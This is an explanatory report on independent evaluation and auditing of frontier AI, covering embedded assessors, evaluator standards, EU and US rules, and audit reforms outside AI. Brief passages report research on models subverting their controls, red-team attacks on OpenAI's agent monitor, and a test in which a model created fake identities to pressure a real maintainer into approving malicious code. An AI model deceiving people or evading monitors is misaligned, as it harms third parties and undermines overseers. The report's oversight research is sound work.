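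Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to test its models, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it benefits if customers trust the models it tests. It has many other clients and can afford to lose this one, but Faculty's evaluation team might come to depend on the contract.

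In October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members had company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

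### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

OpenAI set out its own principles for outside assessors in September. They included giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a company's test was badly designed.

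On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The first two are non-profits. Apollo specialises in studying whether models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire in analysing what happens inside a model. The published terms vary a good deal, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) show.

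| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks, from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
| Subject | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
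| Other limits on publication | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing based on conversations with staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

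Critics focused on how little the assessors could learn from employees. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

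The rule about conversations has a sensible purpose, since one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can't find the records and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. The rule therefore restricts Apollo most when there are no documents, which is also when talking to employees is most useful.

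The ban on Transluce reporting results about internal models is a larger restriction. OpenAI restricted its staff's use of Astra before release and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Under these terms, the public would not learn what Transluce found in a model like that while it remained internal. The OpenAI Foundation's board safety committee will receive the full findings, and it has the authority over the company to act on them.

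Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. METR's part probably comes closest to that promise, because METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed. Goodfire's part is more like consultancy, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

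### Rules written by evaluators

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent. A frontier developer should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
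2. Each company should use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may remove only material that would harm certain important interests, such as intellectual property, privacy or public safety, and only through a time-limited process.
4. Companies should not retaliate against unflattering findings, and funding should continue after them.
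5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work.

The first condition would exclude an evaluator whose fee rises with a good result, but not one that receives a fixed fee from a developer who can choose whether to hire it again. The fourth condition addresses this problem in principle, but the letter does not say where the funding would come from.

The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which includes a checklist for evaluators to publish with their reports. The Forum's members do the kind of work the standard regulates, so they know which restrictions hinder an evaluation, but they have less reason to ask awkward questions about their own finances.

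### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's most detailed public test of these conditions came on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

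Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, leaving out both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

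The estimate relied partly on an index that combines many tests. In METR's main analysis, scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

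Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling of research speed as a warning sign. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

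A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was below the line, while Anthropic's own staff thought the company might have crossed it. Only someone who had seen the private report could have exposed this difference. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold.

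The assessment meets some of the letter's conditions better than others.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis |
| Editorial control | METR controlled its methods and conclusions |
| Access | Better than METR expected, but Anthropic could refuse requests and dropped one planned check |
| Publication | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
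| Protection from retaliation | METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies |

The planned check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was free to disclose this, so readers know that the question remains open. An evaluator without that freedom would have reported only on the remaining questions, and readers would not have known that one had been dropped.

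The redactions were much more serious. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. METR judges redactions by how much the company removed, whether its reasons are sound, whether it balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material matters to the conclusions. The November report includes a table of the missing evidence, which helps with the last criterion, but readers still cannot check the reasoning. In the four-company exercise earlier in the year, METR had reported no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text.

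Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is believable, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. It also fits the letter's exceptions for intellectual property and, arguably, public safety. An assessment can therefore comply with the Forum's limits on what a company may redact and still leave the public without most of the important evidence.

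A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing secrets. The Forum asks for several evaluators in its letter, partly for this reason. For now, the public has the judgement of one team, whose members did not entirely agree on it.

### Conflicts the checklist misses

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies industry influence on science, has criticised the standard and the organisations behind it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he points out that one question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

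One member of METR's assessment team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, but disclosed the talks in the same report and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This was more than the checklist required, and a less careful evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks or arranging the review.

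Bak-Coleman gives two other examples. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's report about four companies, including OpenAI, and the report's checklist omitted his recent job there. Neither example shows that the results were wrong. Few people learn how frontier models work without working for a developer, and excluding everyone who has would make evaluations worse. Having them disclose their ties would do much less harm. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could adopt a similar period. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors already include cool-off periods.

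He also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. Goodfire, for example, now assesses OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still has a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A rival's investment might encourage harsh findings and the prospect of a sale might encourage favorable ones, but the two pressures would not necessarily cancel out.

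Donor ties are harder to deal with. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces connections between AI investors, charities and evaluators, including staff who move among them. Much of the charitable money comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to give where it does the most good and gives heavily to work on catastrophic AI risk. He compares this to an oil company's investors funding a group that inspects oil companies.

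Gyges (2026) makes a similar case, much more angrily, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works there. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits he cannot prove it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

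A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain from a favourable report. But a donor who funds work on AI catastrophe might also expect evaluators to find danger, and an evaluator hired from the effective altruism community may share that expectation. Ties to effective altruism could therefore bias an assessment in favour of a developer or against it.

METR's conclusions about Anthropic do not fully fit either suspicion. METR twice agreed that the risk was low, but it also criticised Anthropic's evidence and said a threshold might have been crossed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team just found what it was looking for. But this is one case, and outsiders cannot rule out bias by checking the work because most of the important evidence is missing.

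METR's policy is for staff to list every potential conflict of interest and consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after reading the list. This test is better than AEF-1's question about current employment because it covers friends, past jobs and donors, but its weakness is that METR applies it to itself.

The hope of future access is the hardest conflict of interest to fix. An evaluator can refuse money and avoid hiring from developers, but it cannot do this work unless they give it access. Gyges contrasts METR with bank supervisors, whose access does not depend on the bank's goodwill. METR had only about 35 employees in September, so losing access to one large developer would affect a good part of its work. If each company used several evaluators, excluding one would do less damage. A legal right of access would prevent developers from keeping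 evaluators out.

### Whether developers act on the findings

An evaluator's independence matters less if developers ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence of what happened after outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings from them.

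The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might represent a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They found a specific, proportionate public response from the company for only 25 of the 179, or 14%.

A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would therefore count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings without a documented response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The study cannot distinguish quiet fixes from inaction, and neither can anyone deciding whether to trust the model, which is a good reason to ask companies to publish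 their responses.

Governments did not make up for the missing responses. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had been used in policy in some way, but only one case involved binding action. Stephen Casper, the first of the study's four authors, also signed the Forum's letter, so he already favoured stronger outside oversight. The counts are still useful because other researchers can dispute the definition and recount.

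More recently, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Repeating the attacks would be the most direct check, and METR has preliminarily agreed to another exercise with OpenAI.

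NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic also led to calls for new regulation of AI that helps build its successors. Those calls depended on METR being able to publish its main conclusion, even without most of the supporting evidence.

### Government testers

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI, sometimes before release. Their staff do not need money from developers or donations from investors, which removes many of Bak-Coleman's objections. But an institute still needs the developer's cooperation unless it has a legal right to test the model. Governments also draw on the same small group of experts. METR, for example, works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

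These institutes can find serious problems. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5, during a test by the UK institute, created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. The result is a useful warning about the model, but it also shows that outside testers can create risks and need to isolate tests of AI agents from people who have not agreed to take part.

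Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network has since changed its name and emphasis. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), it now concentrates on the science of evaluation. Better methods would help every tester, but they do not determine who gets access to a model or what happens after a bad result.

### How much an audit can establish

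An evaluation based on a developer's own records can catch errors and weak arguments, as METR's did, but it gives less protection against a developer that withholds or alters records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. They run from a time-limited audit of a system at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4, which is meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage heads AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, and signed the Forum's letter.

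At the lowest level, an auditor can draw conclusions about what it examined during the audit, but can be much less sure of what the company did before or afterwards. At the highest, the auditor should be able to support a claim about the company's continuing conduct without taking the company's word for it. According to RockCyber's summary, the paper treats AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and recommends that the leading developers aim for AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

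A published level would help readers interpret the word "independent", which currently covers both a six-week pilot with approved staff and eleven weeks with internal research data. It would also discourage companies from presenting a limited audit as proof that all their safeguards work. Honest mistakes are another reason to want more than a document review. An auditor able to test the model version Anthropic's contractors used might have found in an afternoon that its filters were off.

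## What the law asks for: self-assessment, shared standards and licensed verifiers

METR and Transluce could examine only what a developer had agreed to show them. Lawmakers could set the pass mark, choose the tester or give outsiders a right to test, but so far they have mostly done less. The European Union relies on standards that companies help to write and then usually apply to themselves. California and New York require frontier developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. Illinois will require audits from 2028. California and Connecticut are approving verifiers, but hiring one is voluntary.

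### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, attaches many of its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as monitoring students for cheating in exams. The annex covers eight areas, including biometrics, education and employment. Other high-risk systems are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the Act's word for a vendor) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

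The provider, rather than an outside body, does this check in seven of the eight areas, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

| System | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Exam monitoring, hiring and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
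| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the safety law for that product requires |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. The provider can usually choose any of them. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public regulator assesses it instead.

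Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps of a self-assessment. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documents, and checks that its design process matches them. A proctoring vendor could do all this without an outsider ever running the software on a student who was cheating. The result is a supplier's declaration under the definitions in Carnahan and Phelps's primer.

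EU authorities will be able to penalise vendors and withdraw products, which makes such a declaration easier to accept. But they need a reason to investigate, and a student who suspects a fault has no right to read the vendor's technical documents. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

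An amending law in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed who picks the assessor in a few cases. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission is now responsible for any outside assessment of high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, or that form part of a very large online platform. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the assignment if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it, so an assessor can't expect leniency to win it more work from the provider.

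### What a standard adds

The Act contains few numbers. It requires, for example, that the risk left after a provider's precautions be "acceptable", without defining the word. Companies are supposed to get the detail from harmonised standards, which come about in five steps, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks Europe's standards organisations for a standard on a particular requirement.
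2. A committee of experts drafts it.
3. The public can comment, and national standards bodies normally vote.
4. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the matching part of the Act.

This presumption of conformity is valuable to a vendor, who can follow a list of things to do instead of arguing about what "acceptable" means. In biometrics, it also lets the vendor avoid a notified body. The content of the standard is therefore very important, since a proctoring vendor could comply with a weak one by testing only face detection.

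Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, said standards tend to cover processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. The Commission's own checklist for reviewing standards is stricter and requires reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that met that checklist would limit a vendor's control over its protocol much more than the Act does.

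### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write the AI standards. They publish no list of its members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own list of 143 people for *Bias baked in* (2025), mostly using LinkedIn.

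| Members identified | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete, since the Commission says there are more than 200 experts. The campaigners reach 55% by counting companies and consultancies together, and note that consultants do not have to disclose whose interests they represent.

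In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. But it later told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a survey by a JTC 21 task group. The survey may have counted consultants as independents, which might explain the difference. Doing the same with the campaigners' list would put 62% of members outside industry. The public cannot check because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

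A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. One person on a national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. National delegations cast the votes, and Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three of these delegations, though a leader must present the position that the national committee agreed. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers receive EU money to take part. They cannot vote, but they have some influence in other ways. For example, the small-business organisation leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment.

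The Commission argues that the work needs people who know how AI products are built. It told the Ombudsman that applying its usual conflict-of-interest rules to the committee would exclude every company that sells AI. This is a good reason to include vendors on the committee, but it doesn't justify keeping their names and clients secret.

The best evidence that the Commission's review matters is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. According to an expert on JTC 21, large technology companies wanted the committee to adopt it for quality management. The Commission refused to accept it as proof of compliance because it covers risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 wrote a different standard, after more than a year's delay.

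The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, reached a similar view in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them, but she asked it to press the standards organisations for more openness.

Karen Yeung and a colleague named Shaw want a bigger change, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They propose that the Commission itself preside over the rules for politically contested digital products, through what the Act calls common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do this but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

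### The timetable after the 2026 changes

The committee's deadline slipped from April 2025 to August 2026, the month when most high-risk rules were due to apply, according to slides in a paper from the Council of the European Union. To save time, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public consultation on a draft goes well, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. Vendors may therefore rely on a weak test until a second edition appears, even if someone spots the weakness during the consultation.

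The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers how a provider should run its quality management system but does not include a test of any product. Following it creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited the standard.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay gives the committee time to finish, but a vendor that sells proctoring software to a university in December 2026 won't have to complete even a self-assessment for another year.

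### Frontier models: a code and two state laws

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can use the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that may pose systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as another whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable, and when the developer searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator.

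The code goes further than most voluntary frameworks because outside testing is the default. But the developer chooses the evaluator and defines how much risk is acceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the drafting process, in which developers met the chairs in workshops that other groups could not attend.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which should make it easier to spot late revisions like the one SaferAI criticised. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

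New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

Both laws make it riskier for a developer to break a promise, but let the developer decide what to promise. An official can check whether a developer tested every six months as its framework promised, but has almost nothing to enforce if the framework says only that the developer "may consider" outside testing. The advantage is that a legislature doesn't have to write technical tests that could be out of date within a year.

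*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted in June 2025 that lawmakers in New York and Illinois were considering annual third-party audits. Only Illinois has made them compulsory for frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's 2026 law as the first state law to require them.

### Licensed verifiers

Several newer laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws and bills. Illinois's law belongs in the comparison, although its auditors need no licence.

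| Law or bill | Who approves the assessor | Who must use one | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | No body named | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Catastrophic risks |
| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Safety and risk, using the IVO's documented methods |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Nobody | Standards set by the state |
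| Great American AI Act (federal draft, June 2026) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Frontier developers, twice a year | Catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill as introduced, July 2026) | Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Catastrophic risks |

Kalkar and colleagues describe no provision in any of these measures that assigns an auditor to a company or funds the audit from another source. Companies will therefore probably choose their own auditors, from an approved list where there is one, and pay them. Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. The strength of this protection depends on whether a firm that earns most of its income from audit fees would count as independent.

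Approval can still help by keeping out unqualified firms. Under SB 813, an organisation must show expertise, independence and documented methods to be designated. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors in California to register with the state by 2029. Registration lets customers see who the auditors are, but it is not evidence that their tests are good.

Connecticut's pilot is the only enacted scheme in the table in which the state sets the standard. It also gives companies a reason to volunteer, because a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. That could be unfair to a plaintiff if the test didn't cover the harm. Suppose an IVO verifies that a hiring tool treats men and women equally, and an older applicant then sues for age discrimination. The certificate would be accurate but almost irrelevant, and a jury might still give it weight. Kalkar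 and colleagues propose that each finding apply only to the version, use and conditions the IVO examined, and that the public statement list what the IVO did not examine.

An Ohio bill, HB 628, would let each independent verification organization (IVO) choose which risks to assess. A vendor could then look for a verifier that doesn't assess the product's weakest point, much as it can now choose a convenient metric.

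Verifiers also need information that vendors may not hand over. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for records, the agency failed to provide credible and complete data in time, which hampered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO should be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it. They work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, so they would benefit from more demand for it, but this proposal would make an IVO's certificates harder to get.

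They complain mainly that lawmakers have concentrated on catastrophes. All the compulsory audits in the table are for frontier developers, so none would cover a vendor of document-review software, exam proctoring or hospital alarms unless it also built frontier models. Developers have encouraged this focus. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain causes.

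A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites it as an example of a law too narrow to change much. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law gave employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it covered their tools, so the others had not necessarily broken it, but that discretion weakens the audit requirement.

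Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by 4 December 2026, when Transformer published *The strongest AI bills yet*. It reported that three current proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so their access, unlike METR's, would not depend on a developer's goodwill. By contrast, the June draft would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would have removed one reason for them to be careful.

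### Penalties for false accuracy claims

Consumer law already applies to some vendors that no audit rule covers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that makes deceptive claims about a product, whatever test the company used.

In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of 53%. Guessing would score 50% if half the texts came from AI. Workado had claimed that the tool was trained on a wide range of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that it had been trained to classify only academic text. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim.

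The FTC's December 2024 case against IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, followed the same pattern. The company had advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. It also cited NIST tests in which the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision's claim was easy to disprove because NIST had a test that the company did not control.

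These cases protect buyers only after a vendor has made a claim, and usually after people have relied on it. They are also poorly suited to the more common problem of an accurate figure from a favourable test. Epic's figures for its first sepsis alarm, for example, were accurate under the company's own definition. And if a proctoring vendor never publishes a detection rate, the FTC has no number to check.

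## Changing who pays the tester, and fixing the test in advance

The new AI audit laws mostly leave companies to choose and pay their own auditors. In some other fields, governments have taken that choice away, or testers have had to name their main measure before seeing any results. Researchers have studied the effects of these changes, and the most direct evidence comes from factories in western India.

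### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. Many had to use a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report.

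Audit prices were a sign that these safeguards were not working. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, too little to cover all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules worked like this:

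1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

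Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants audited under the old rules. They found 56% of those readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported a share 29 percentage points higher. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller.

The table illustrates the false reporting with readings for airborne particles. It gives the share that fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

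| | Auditors' reports | Colleges' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The new rules reduced false reporting but did not end it. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

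The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator seldom acted on small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An accurate report gave a plant little reason to clean up unless a penalty was likely to follow.

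### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the repeat checks together, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They thought the parts depended on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could simply keep the extra money, and one who faced checks but needed the plant's business would still have a reason to be lenient.

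The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, and the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

Italy changed how auditors were assigned without adopting the rest of the Gujarat package. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who checked their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which began in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had switched with towns still waiting. Debt repayments rose by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%, largely because towns collected more property tax.

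The share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57% to 1%. The reform had a larger effect where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and so still hoped for reappointment. This fits the idea that the prospect of more work makes auditors lenient. But the draw also brought in thousands of new auditors, and Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits.

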